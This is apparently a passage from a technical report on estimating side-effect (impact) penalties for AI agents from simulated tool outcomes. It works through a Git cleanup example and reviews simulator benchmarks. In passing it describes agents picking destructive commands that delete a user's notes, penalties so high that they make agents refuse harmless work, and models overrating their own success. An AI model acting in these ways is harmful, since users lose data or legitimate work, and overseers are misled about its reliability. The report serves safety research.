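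The checklist also has to cover Git's storage, because `git clean -fd` and `git stash -u` leave the same files in the project folder, but only `git stash -u` saves a copy of what it removes. If the checklist has no entry for that copy, the two commands get the same penalty, and the agent picks `git clean -fd` because it has the higher task score.

### Asking a model for the probability

The way to fill in the table with the least compute is to describe a predicted state to a language model and ask how likely a competent agent would be to achieve the goal from there. This takes one call per goal and branch, and it suits questions that depend on general knowledge, such as whether a package manager usually keeps spare copies.

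Models have been poor at a related judgement, estimating an agent's chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, how likely an agent built on the same model was to succeed at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The models were far too confident when they reviewed finished work. Gemini, for example, predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%.

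Kaddour and colleagues also tested estimates made before anything had run, which an impact penalty requires. The models could read the code but not change or execute it. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. The researchers also calculated how often a task the agent later solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini scored 53%, GPT 62% and Claude 64%.

Overconfidence alone does little harm to the penalty, because the formula subtracts one estimate from another. If a model's estimates are 20 points too high in both branches, the error cancels. The penalty becomes unreliable when the model gives similar estimates for attainable and unattainable goals. If it estimates 99% for every state, all the differences are zero and every command looks harmless.

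This also affects which remedies are worth trying. Kaddour and colleagues found that models became less overconfident about finished work when the prompt told them to look for bugs. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, and a nearly uniform drop like that would mostly cancel in the subtraction. Gemini's fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, which would make real differences easier to see, though with 100 tasks the contrast could be due to chance.

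Judging whether notes can be recovered is probably easier than judging whether an agent will fix a difficult bug. If the predicted state clearly shows that the only copy is gone, a current model should have little trouble. It is harder to judge recovery when a file might be in a backup or a service might restart by itself.

It may help to show the model both branches at once. *R-WoM* found that separate scores could miss subtle differences between plausible simulated futures, so it chooses between actions by having the model rank the futures against each other. A penalty needs more than a ranking, because the agent has to weigh the size of the loss against the task score, but a model could still read the two predicted states side by side and give a probability for each.

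### Counting successes in simulated attempts

Attainable utility is defined by what an agent could achieve if it tried, so another approach is to have it try in simulation. The agent starts from a predicted state and pursues the auxiliary goal for up to $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon, and the simulator supplies the result of each step. The estimate is the share of $n$ attempts that succeed.

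The attempts can reveal practical obstacles that a quick judgement misses, such as a program that needs a password from the deleted `.env`. They also leave a record that a person can check. For example, the record of a successful attempt to recover the notes after `git stash -u` would include `git stash pop`, the command that restores them.

However, the agent can succeed in a simulation by doing things that don't work in reality. Long and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They had an agent solve each task in the real game and in a simulation, then replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the agent succeeded at 97% of the tasks in simulation, close to its 93% in the real game, but only 3% of the action sequences from the simulation worked when replayed.

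One transcript shows how this can happen. The agent tried to place a tissue box with the command `put`, which the real game does not accept. The simulator reported that the box was in place, and everything afterwards was consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env, which consults records of past play and tracks the state, correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then asked for help, found that the right command was `move`, and finished the task. Overall, agents using Trace2Env succeeded at 88% of tasks in simulation, and 85% of their action sequences worked on replay. The gap was wider on SciWorld, a text game of science experiments, with 87.5% success in simulation and 60% on replay.

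A high success rate in simulation is weak evidence unless developers have checked that actions that work in the simulator also work on the real system. For an impact penalty, they can only partly check this. They can replay harmless action sequences on a test machine, but they can't replay sequences that start from a disaster on the real machine.

Using few attempts per branch can also inflate the penalty. With five attempts, the estimated success rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose a command has no effect on a goal, and the agent would achieve that goal 80% of the time in either branch. The two estimates will usually differ by chance, and because the penalty ignores the sign of the difference, these errors don't cancel out on average. With $\lambda = 1$ and goals like this one, a harmless command would receive an average penalty of about 0.19. Twenty attempts per branch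 would roughly halve that, but would require four times as many simulated attempts.

The penalty also depends on the agent's own skill. If the agent fails at a goal in both branches, the difference is zero no matter what the command destroyed. If it would succeed only 20% of the time after doing nothing, no command can lower its success rate by more than 0.2. Good auxiliary goals are therefore ones the agent can already achieve reliably. A success rate also ignores speed, so the stash in the example has a penalty of exactly zero, whereas with discounted values it would have a small one.

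### Searching a generated program

The third approach simulates the tools with executable code and uses ordinary search to find what is achievable. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a language model writes such code. It first identifies the rules, the operations the tools offer and the facts that make up the state. It then turns the facts into Python variables and the operations into Python functions. For the Git example, the variables would include the files in the folder and the copies in Git's storage, and the functions would include `clean`, `stash` and `stash_pop`.

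A search program can then start from each predicted state and try sequences of functions until one achieves the goal. This suits both penalties because their definitions require the best available route, and the search finds it regardless of how skilled a particular agent is. The search also counts the steps, which reachability needs. If an exhaustive search finds no route, none exists within the program.

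The number of possible sequences grows quickly, since ten functions and ten steps give ten billion. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) handles this with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences and concentrates on the moves that have turned out best so far. A language model translates the rules of a game into Python functions for legal moves, the effects of moves, and the end of the game, and the search uses these functions to plan. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested.

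The search relies on the program being correct, and a program that runs can still be wrong. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write formal models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict check for internal consistency, but only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference version. The average score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. The score also drops for some harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two, so the low average doesn't mean that most of the formal models were useless.

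Some of the differences were not harmless. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out, and a compact game grew to 101 states. The models mostly added things in games, but when Djaffal and colleagues used open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly left things out. Both matter here because an added function can make a file seem recoverable when it isn't, and a missing function can hide a real way to recover it.

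Repeating the same prompt often gave a different program, even with settings meant to minimize randomness. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game matched the reference all three times. An agent computing a penalty should therefore generate the program once and use it in every branch. Otherwise the penalty would partly reflect differences between programs.

Testing the program on random actions is not enough either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that a generated game model that predicts moves accurately in random play isn't necessarily good enough to plan with. Its tests used rules that rarely come into play, and an impact penalty depends on this kind of rule. If a thousand random Git commands include hardly any with the option `-x`, a program that mishandles the option will pass almost every test and still give the wrong answer for `git clean -fdx`.

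Generated programs seem most promising for tools like Git, whose rules are well documented and whose relevant state is small. They are a poor fit for a goal such as "the customer can still get a refund", which may depend on a person's decision.

### How many calls does it take?

Simulated attempts are by far the most expensive of these methods. With $k$ candidates, $m$ goals, $n$ attempts per goal and $H$ steps per attempt, the number of calls to the simulator is about

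$$(k+1)(1 + mnH)$$

There are $k+1$ branches, one for each candidate and one for doing nothing. Each branch needs one call to predict the immediate result and $mnH$ calls for the attempts. With three candidates, three goals, five attempts and ten steps, choosing a single command takes $4 \times 151 = 604$ calls. A task of 30 commands would need about 18,000.

This count includes only simulator calls. If a separate model plays the agent, each simulated step also requires a call to that model, which brings the total for one command to about 1,200. The total is lower if some attempts succeed early. Because the attempts don't depend on each other, the agent can run them in parallel, so the delay may be no longer than about 11 simulator calls in a row.

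Direct judgement replaces each set of attempts with a single question, so the same choice takes $4 \times (1+3) = 16$ calls. Generating and testing a program may take many calls, but after that each search uses only ordinary computing time, and the agent can reuse the program for later decisions that involve the same tools.

*R-WoM* uses several shortcuts that would also work here. Its simulator writes a whole sequence of steps in one answer instead of making one call per step. In the example above, that would reduce 604 calls to 64, though each answer would be longer. The agent proposes several candidates only when it is unsure what to do, and it removes duplicates before simulating. For instance, `git clean -fdx` and `git clean -f -d -x` are the same command and need only one simulation.

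With a penalty, the agent can reduce the number of model calls in other ways. The estimates for doing nothing don't depend on the candidates, so the agent can usually reuse them after a command that only reads files. It could also skip the procedure for commands that obviously change nothing, such as listing a folder. Perhaps the most sensible option is to use direct judgement by default and simulate attempts only when a command removes something and the judgement is uncertain. The agent would then use most of its calls on the few commands that might do lasting damage.

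### What researchers have built so far

A literature search in December 2026 found no system that computes either relative reachability or AUP in full on simulated tool states, though researchers have tested many of the parts. Djaffal and colleagues cite both kinds of penalty as a reason to care about the quality of generated models, but they did not measure how the models' errors affect planning or estimates of reversibility.

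Overman and Bayati replace AUP's learned values with evaluators but keep the form of its penalty, $\sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$, where $q_i$ is evaluator $i$'s score and $a_0$ is the designated cautious action.

Song and colleagues' system, EELMA, estimates an agent's *empowerment*, which is how much its choice of action influences the states it reaches later. Their measure is

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

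where $s_*$ is a state some random number of steps in the future. The fraction compares how likely that state is once the action is known with how likely it was before. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An agent shut in between two squares has almost no empowerment, and one that can push the boxes around it has much more.

EELMA learns from text records of earlier runs. It turns each observation and action into a list of numbers and trains a network to tell whether a later observation came from the same run or a different one. It does this once with the action included and once without, and the difference between the two scores gives the estimate. In gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

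The measure also gave a higher score to an important action that nobody had labeled. On a simulated shopping site, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The second score can be negative because the measure only approximates empowerment, which is never negative. AUP would probably penalize the same kind of action, because administrator access increases the ability to pursue many goals.

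EELMA is poorly suited to computing a penalty because it needs hundreds of recorded runs and does not simulate a command that the agent is still considering. It also measures influence under the agent's usual behavior, so if the agent never opens `notes.txt`, deleting the file barely affects the agent's empowerment. Attainable utility, by contrast, depends on whether the agent could recover the notes if it tried.

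Varied outcomes can also inflate EELMA's estimate of influence. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. An agent applying such a measure to simulated tools would have to be sure that the variety came from the environment and not from the simulator's wording.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, before a tool call runs, whether the agent could undo it. A person writes rules in advance for how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the program searches these rules for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. It does not use a language model to predict the result. The sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, equal to the score of its weakest step. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a remedy that involves a loss, such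 as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible or external effect scores 0. The system blocks any call that scores below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on customer-service tasks in three fields. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. The gains were largest for weaker models handling airline bookings, while stronger models often did worse. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the system prevented.

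POLAR resembles relative reachability, but it has no auxiliary goals and does not compare the call with doing nothing. It also doesn't measure how much a call destroys. If Git's commands had such rules, `git clean -fd` and `git clean -fdx` would both score 0, although the first destroys a file of notes and the second also destroys the settings and the libraries. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses an even simpler method, labeling each tool call in advance by how reversible it is. Applying the labels involves no language model, so the method is predictable and takes little compute, but people still have to write and check the labels.

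## How accurate are predictions of a single step?

The penalty formula needs a predicted state for each candidate action, and its result can't be better than those predictions. Researchers usually test the predictions one step at a time. They take a recorded session, give the simulator everything up to some point plus the next action, and compare its prediction with what really happened. These tests measure the simulator under favorable conditions, because it always starts from the true history and its earlier mistakes can't affect later predictions.

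Published scores range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of that spread comes from how much the action changes its environment and how strictly the test compares the prediction with the actual result.

### Predicting that nothing happens

In an early test from 2024, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict what actions would do in text games. They separated the direct effect of an action from what the game does in response. If an agent turns on a tap above a cup, the tap being on is the direct effect and the cup filling up is the follow-on effect. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of direct changes correctly, but at most 49.7% of follow-on changes. When it had to predict both at once, it tended to concentrate on the direct change and missed some follow-on changes that it got right when asked for those alone. Side effects are often follow-on effects, so this was a bad sign for impact penalties, though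 GPT-4 is now long out of date. The task was feasible for people, since four of the researchers averaged 80% on a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time.

A year later, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same games. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for accurate predictions. Its overall accuracy almost caught up with GPT-4's, but it got there in a different way:

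| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after learning from examples | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning as well | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 45 points on steps that change nothing but by only 10 on steps that change something. The overall figures imply that about 59% of the test steps changed nothing, so a program that always predicted "no change" would have scored about 59%, close to both models' scores. It would be useless as a basis for a penalty because every command would look harmless. Overall accuracy therefore means little for this purpose without a separate figure for steps that change something.

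Wu and colleagues also trained the small model to list the changes that a click makes to a web page. *Precision* is the share of listed changes that are real, *coverage* (or recall) is the share of real changes that are listed, and the *F1 score* is a kind of average of the two that is high only if both are. After reinforcement learning, precision was 72.8% and F1 was 65.1%. For a penalty, it would be better to know precision and coverage separately, since an invented deletion and a missed one have opposite effects on it.

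Newer models still show a gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged states. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated systems, including one that manages investment funds and one that handles logins on phones. Each model received the complete state before the call and the tool's source code, which made the task easier. It then wrote the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. A program applied those changes and compared the result with the real state.

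When a call changed nothing, the models got the state right 97–100% of the time. When a call did change something, their accuracy fell so steeply that Liu and colleagues call it the "state-change cliff". These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Number of changes | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

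With three to six changes, the predicted reply was right about three times in four, but the predicted state was right only about one time in twelve. An agent that saw only the replies would greatly overestimate how well the simulator predicts the state.

The state figures, however, probably understate how accurate the penalties would be. A single wrong field counts as failure, and some fields depend on information such as the time, which a model can't always work out from its input. If the simulator gets every deletion right but writes the wrong time in a log, the test marks the state as wrong even though the penalty is right. The models in these main tests also answered without reasoning first. The 8.5% figure therefore means that a good score on replies is no evidence of a good score on states, not that eleven penalties in twelve would be wrong.

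### Matching a reply word for word

Most tests look only at the reply. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a very strict version, in which a prediction counts only if it matches the real response exactly. They covered five environments: the household game ALFWorld, the science game SciWorld, a set of text adventures called TextWorld, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and StableToolBench, which consists of calls to online tools. They prompted seven general-purpose models, with no examples or with three, and fine-tuned two small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on records from each environment. These are the best results in each group:

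| Environment | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49.3% |

Every prompted model scored 0% on StableToolBench, with or without examples. This score exaggerates how bad the predictions were, because one different word is enough to fail and an online tool's reply can contain names, prices and identifiers that nobody could guess. On a more lenient measure, F1 on the individual words, the prompted models still scored only between 6% and 14%, while the fine-tuned ones scored about 79%.

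Exact matching partly tests whether a model knows the wording an environment uses. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35.1% on ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o mini at 45.2%. With three examples, GPT-5 scored 67.1%, probably because they showed it the wording of the game's replies, not because they taught it how household objects work. In TextWorld, as Li and colleagues point out, several descriptions can fit the same state, so the true accuracy there is higher than the table suggests.

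The fine-tuned scores of 99.9% and 98.6% are impressive, but the small models had learned from 40,000 recorded sessions in each of those two games. In both games, the simulators also received a full description of the starting state, including things the player had not yet seen, such as the contents of a closed drawer. No complete description was available in TextWorld, and much of the state of the shop and the online tools is hidden by nature. A company computer is more like the shop than the household game. It might have plenty of old logs to learn from, but the simulator would not receive a full description of the disk.

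### AgentWorldBench

AgentWorldBench tests simulators on tools that agents really use. The Qwen team released it along with its own simulator in June 2026. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it has 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment. The team ran agents based on five strong models on the tasks of nine existing benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. It used the first turn, the last turn and three in between from each session in a text environment, so the benchmark tests a simulator both when it has almost no information about the machine and when it has a long history to track.

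A language model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real output and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions:

- Format is whether the output has the right structure, such as a valid shell prompt.
- Factuality is whether the stated facts are correct.
- Consistency is whether the output agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- Realism is whether it behaves like the real environment in style and in the values it gives.
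- Quality is whether it is complete without being padded.

The final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of predictions were right. A prediction with perfect formatting and one serious factual error could still score quite well.

| Simulator | Terminal | Search | Average over seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.73 | 37.82 | 58.71 |
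| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 35.14 | 56.59 |

The 58.71 average is the highest in the test, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 4.8 has the best Terminal score, 59.18, and Qwen-AgentWorld has the best Search score, 37.82. Search is the hardest environment for every model because web content changes constantly and a simulator may need facts newer than its training data. Software engineering and connected tools are easier, with best scores of 68.49 and 70.10.

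Factuality was the weakest dimension. To check that this didn't depend on the judge, the team had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same predictions. Some judges were stricter than others, but all three ranked the simulators almost identically and scored factuality lowest and format and consistency highest. The simulators were therefore better at producing realistic terminal output than at getting the facts in it right. Language models have this weakness in other uses too, but it is a problem for an impact penalty because the penalty depends more on facts, such as what happens to a user's files, than on whether the output looks authentic.

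### Newer models

All of those models predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models in December 2026. In October, Long and colleagues tested some models released in between on part of AgentWorldBench, using the same judge. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 on Terminal, below Claude Opus 4.8's score in the original test, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65, slightly above it. With Trace2Env, which here drew on 20 recorded terminal sessions, their scores rose to 65.42 and 64.12. The recordings account for only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about 10 points, because Trace2Env raised its score to 60.06 even without any material from them.

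More recently, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in *GlobeBench*. They wrote or adapted 1,632 items from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue, and executed each action to obtain the correct answer. A prediction passes only if the whole answer is right, apart from harmless differences such as the order of fields. Programs grade the clear cases and a language model grades the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. There were 631 items that no model passed.

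Saban and colleagues also sorted the items by how far the effects of an action reach:

| What the action changes | Mean success of 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.49% |
| One thing that the action names | 27.12% |
| Two or more things that it names | 27.54% |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | 5.10% |

This is the most interesting result so far for impact penalties, because the worst commands tend to be in the last row. For example, `git clean -fdx` doesn't name any of the files it deletes, unlike `rm notes.txt`.

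The 5.10% figure needs a lot of caution because 945 of the 977 items in that group are artificial audits with very long histories. The action that decides the answer may be hundreds of turns back, the answer itself is long, and one wrong value anywhere fails the item. Among the 14 items with short histories, about 40% of predictions were right, close to the figure for actions that change nothing. Fourteen items are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the long audits rather than from unnamed effects as such. On a smaller set of 32 items about side effects that spread from one thing to another, the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld passed 15. That is better than the typical general-purpose model, though the difference could be due to chance.

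The long audits test an ability that agents need, keeping track of facts that no output displays. In one audit, a number attached to a resource determines whether people may change that resource, and the session sets or changes the number 49 times without ever printing it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the right value, 89, and reached the right decision. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied all the rules correctly to that value, and wrongly predicted a refusal. In a shorter example, from a game, earlier turns had used up a crafting quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed, which was reasonable from the last command alone, but the limit had been in the history for eleven turns.

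GPT-6 Astra passed 34.29% of the items in which an action affects things it doesn't name, and the next best model passed 8.39%. So the spring 2026 scores probably understate what the strongest models can do now, though it is hard to say by how much. GPT-6 Sol, released in the same month as Astra, scored 25.00% overall, no better than the older GPT-5.5.

The averages also count refusals as failures. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking blocked many of the requests, including 1,309 of the 1,632 sent to Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.35% although it refused 675 items. It got about 45% of the others right, but those may have been easier. Refusals are also a practical problem for an agent that relies on a simulator, because predictions are especially useful for commands that look like attacks.

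### Files the simulator has never seen

For penalties, AgentWorldBench's matching rule matters more than any of its scores. Under this rule, which comes from Qwen-AgentWorld's training, predictions only have to be plausible for files that were already on the machine and for details that differ every time, such as process numbers and timestamps. Content that follows from earlier steps, such as the result of a calculation or the text of a file that the agent wrote, must match exactly, so the test does measure whether simulators' predictions are consistent with the information they were given.

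An impact penalty depends on exactly the content that the rule excuses, because a deletion destroys whatever was there before. Suppose two machines each have a folder called `measurements` that nobody has opened during the session. One folder holds the only copy of a year's readings, and the other holds an empty placeholder file. The agent is considering running `rm -r measurements`, and one of its auxiliary goals is to redraw a chart from the readings.

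Suppose that on the first machine the agent could achieve that goal with a value of 0.8 if it did nothing, and 0 after the deletion. The goal then contributes 0.8 to the sum of differences. On the second machine, the agent can't make the chart either way, so the goal contributes 0. The simulator receives the same prompt and history in both cases, so it has no basis for giving the two machines different answers. Its penalty must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

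Training on this benchmark would not fix that, because the input lacks the necessary information. A stronger model would have the same problem, though it might be better at detecting that the information is missing.

Requiring an exact match wouldn't help either. Every simulator would fail on such files, much as the prompted models did on StableToolBench, so the test would no longer distinguish good simulators from bad ones. It would be more useful to let the simulator answer "unknown" and to score that answer higher than invented contents. The agent could then run a harmless command to look in the folder.

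Simulators scored lowest on factuality even though the judge did not mark them down for not knowing the contents of unseen files. The benchmark also deducts points for flaws that need not affect a penalty, such as wordy output. The overall score could therefore overstate or understate how well a simulator would support a penalty, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

### Programs that run but describe something else

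Simulators that consist of generated code can be tested without running any risky command, but passing such tests is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Nearly all the generated games in Djaffal and colleagues' study passed, but only 28 matched the reference version. The mean F1 of 0.366 overstates how well the typical game did, because a minority of exact or nearly exact matches pulled the average up. The median was only 0.178.

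They calculate the score by matching the players, states and actions of the two versions, so that different names don't count as errors, and then following both for up to three moves. Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated version reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated version that the reference justifies. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a mean F1 of 0.498. Claude Opus 5 came last with 0.171, mainly because it added so much that the reference didn't justify. Its precision was 0.142.

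These figures reflect the models' tendency to add things in games and leave them out in open-ended situations. In the games, all five models had higher coverage than precision. In the open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five had a precision between 0.77 and 0.86 but covered only 21–38% of the features that the researchers expected. Claude Opus 5 was again the exception, covering 72% with a precision of 0.45. Models may embellish when the rules are clear and simplify when they aren't, but the two kinds of task used different references and scoring methods, which may explain part of the contrast.

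Of the 107 generated games that did not match the reference exactly, 99 had a different number of terminal states, meaning states in which the game is over. Reachability depends on which states an agent can still leave, so a generated program that puts these dead ends in the wrong places can easily give the wrong answer about what is irreversible.

The results were also sensitive to wording because the situations were open-ended. In one workplace scenario, Djaffal and colleagues changed only the country. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a model with 8 states and two steps from evidence to action for India, and a chain of 16 states for the United States. The researchers generated only one version for each country, so the difference may be chance. Either way, the two models could produce different penalties for the same action.

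Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether these low scores mean that penalties computed from generated programs would be wrong, and they stress that several ways of formalizing a situation can be equally valid. In some games all five language models disagreed with the reference, which may reflect the game more than the models. The mean F1 for a single game ranged from 0.095 to 0.634, a wider range than between the best and worst language models. Their comparison also stops after three moves, so it can't detect differences that first appear later.

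A generated program's F1 can easily be a poor guide to the accuracy of its penalties. Suppose a correct program for Git has a state in which the notes are in the stash, and a function `stash_pop` that brings them back. If a generated program splits that state into two, one for each day the stash might have been made, its F1 falls, but the penalty is unchanged because the notes are still one step away. If another generated program has all the right states but leaves out `stash_pop`, its F1 may fall only a little, but nothing in that program brings the notes back. Stashing them then gets the same penalty as deleting them, so the agent would lose its reason to prefer the safe command.

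### What a test for impact penalties would score

None of these tests measures the error that matters here, which is the difference between the penalty calculated from a simulated outcome and the penalty the agent would have calculated from the real one. Testers could measure it directly on a disposable machine. They would save a copy of the system, run the command, and have a capable agent try each auxiliary goal. Then they would restore the copy and have the agent try the same goals without running the command. This would give a reference value for each branch, even for commands far too dangerous to run on a machine anyone cares about. The simulator would then predict both branches, and the testers would compare the penalty from its predictions with the penalty from the real runs.

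Scoring simulators on the penalty their predictions produce, rather than on the predicted text, would change which errors count. Take the earlier example of the project folder, where `git clean -fd` deletes `notes.txt`, and add 100 temporary files that the command also deletes. One simulator misses one of the temporary files and another misses `notes.txt`, but each predicts the other 100 deletions, so they get the same F1 and both fail an exact comparison of states. With the values used before, the real penalty is 0.333, and the first simulator's prediction gives the same penalty. The second simulator's prediction gives a penalty of 0, which raises the command's final score from 0.467 to 0.8. Stashing scores 0.65, so the agent would run the command and delete the notes.

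That suggests reporting both the error in the penalty, with its sign, and how often the error makes the agent choose a different command. Even a small error can change a close decision, while a large error does no immediate harm if the agent still chooses the same command.

The mix of commands also matters, because most of an agent's commands only read files or print something, so "no change" would be the right prediction for many steps in a realistic sample. Results should be reported separately for harmless commands, commands that name what they change, and commands that change something without naming it, as *GlobeBench* does for its own items. A test should also include pairs of machines like the two with the `measurements` folder, where the only right answer from the history alone is that the contents are unknown.

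Some parts of a fair test already exist. Liu and colleagues score the reply and the state separately, and the test could use their method of applying a predicted list of changes to a known starting state with almost no modification. The difficult commands could come from Zhong and colleagues, who wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command has a destructive effect that its wording doesn't reveal, such as deleting source files or overwriting a configuration. Without the special filesystem they designed, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it took apart a compiled program to see what it did and then asked the user. GitHub's Copilot also avoided the damage in only one, after reading the scripts that the command would run. The test would have to give the simulator those scripts, or let it fetch them, because a prediction based on the command alone would be a guess.

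## Which prediction errors make the penalty too low or too high?

An agent may do damage if the penalty is too low, and may refuse harmless work or reject the safest command if it is too high. A simulator's accuracy score doesn't show which problem to expect, because two errors of the same size can push the penalty in opposite directions.

An *omission error* is a real change that the simulator fails to predict, and it often makes the penalty too low. An *invention error* is a change, object or option that the simulator predicts but that does not exist. Inventions often make the penalty too high, but an invented backup can make it too low because it makes a deletion look harmless.

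### How an error moves the penalty

Take a single auxiliary goal. Let $V_a$ be its true attainability after the action and $V_\varnothing$ its true attainability if the agent does nothing. Let $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$ be the errors in the two estimates, positive when an estimate is too high. The estimated loss is then

$$\hat V_\varnothing - \hat V_a = (V_\varnothing - V_a) + (e_\varnothing - e_a)$$

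Only the difference between the two prediction errors affects the estimated loss. The loss looks too small when predictions are too optimistic about the state after the action, and too large when they are too optimistic about the state after doing nothing.

| Mistake | Example | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing damage | `git clean -fdx` seems to leave `.env` in place | Too low |
| Inventing a way to recover | The deleted notes seem to be in a backup | Too low |
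| Missing something the agent could lose | A folder of measurements seems to be empty | Too low |
| Inventing damage | `git stash -u` seems to discard the notes | Too high |
| Missing a way to recover | A real backup goes unnoticed | Too high |
| Inventing something to lose | An empty folder seems to hold a year's readings | Too high |
| Making an equal error in both branches | The agent seems 20 points more capable than it is | Correct |

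Errors cancel only if they change both values by the same amount, which may not happen even when the simulator makes the same false assumption in both branches. For example, the simulator might wrongly assume that a nightly backup has copied `notes.txt`. If the agent does nothing, the notes are still in the folder, so their attainability is 1 with or without a backup. If the agent runs `git clean -fd`, the assumed backup raises their estimated attainability from 0 to 1. The simulator then predicts no difference between the branches, so the penalty is too low.

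The penalty can also miss a loss when the predictions for both branches are too pessimistic. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the compiler is broken, building the project offline seems impossible in both branches, so the penalty doesn't count the harm done by deleting the libraries.

AUP also penalizes gains, so the table is incomplete for AUP. If a command would give the agent administrator access and the simulator misses this, the penalty is too low. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the agent would gain access, the penalty is too high. A large enough optimistic error can also make the penalty too high by turning a small loss into a larger apparent gain. Suppose a command reduces the agent's ability to achieve some goal by 0.1, and the simulator overestimates the remaining ability by 0.5. The command then appears to increase that ability by 0.4, so AUP's penalty is four times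 the correct size, while a penalty on decreases alone would be zero.

### The repository example with wrong predictions

In the earlier example, an agent has to clean up a project folder that contains local settings in `.env`, someone's `notes.txt` and a folder of downloaded libraries. With correct predictions and $\lambda = 1$, it stashes the notes and loses nothing. The table shows the final scores when the simulator makes a single mistake, with the winning score in bold:

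| What the simulator gets wrong | `git clean -fdx` | `git clean -fd` | `git stash -u` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.033 | 0.467 | **0.65** |
| It misses the deletion of `.env` | 0.367 | 0.467 | **0.65** |
| It overlooks what `-x` does | **0.667** | 0.467 | 0.65 |
| It invents a backup of `notes.txt` | 0.367 | **0.8** | 0.65 |
| It predicts that the stash discards the notes | 0.033 | **0.467** | 0.317 |

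If the model fails to predict that `git clean -fdx` will delete `.env`, the command's penalty falls from 0.967 to 0.633, but the agent still chooses the stash. If the model wrongly predicts that the notes are backed up, the penalty of `git clean -fd` falls by the same amount, and the agent runs the command and destroys the notes. The drop is larger than the stash's 0.183 lead over `git clean -fd` but smaller than its 0.617 lead over `git clean -fdx`.

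Mistakes with a common cause can add up. A simulator that overlooks `-x` misses the deletion of both `.env` and the libraries. These omissions lower the penalty just enough that the agent chooses `git clean -fdx` and loses all three things.

In the last row, the simulator overestimates the safe command's penalty, so the agent runs `git clean -fd` instead, which also destroys the notes. Overestimates are therefore safe only if they raise the penalties for harmful commands at least as much as those for harmless ones.

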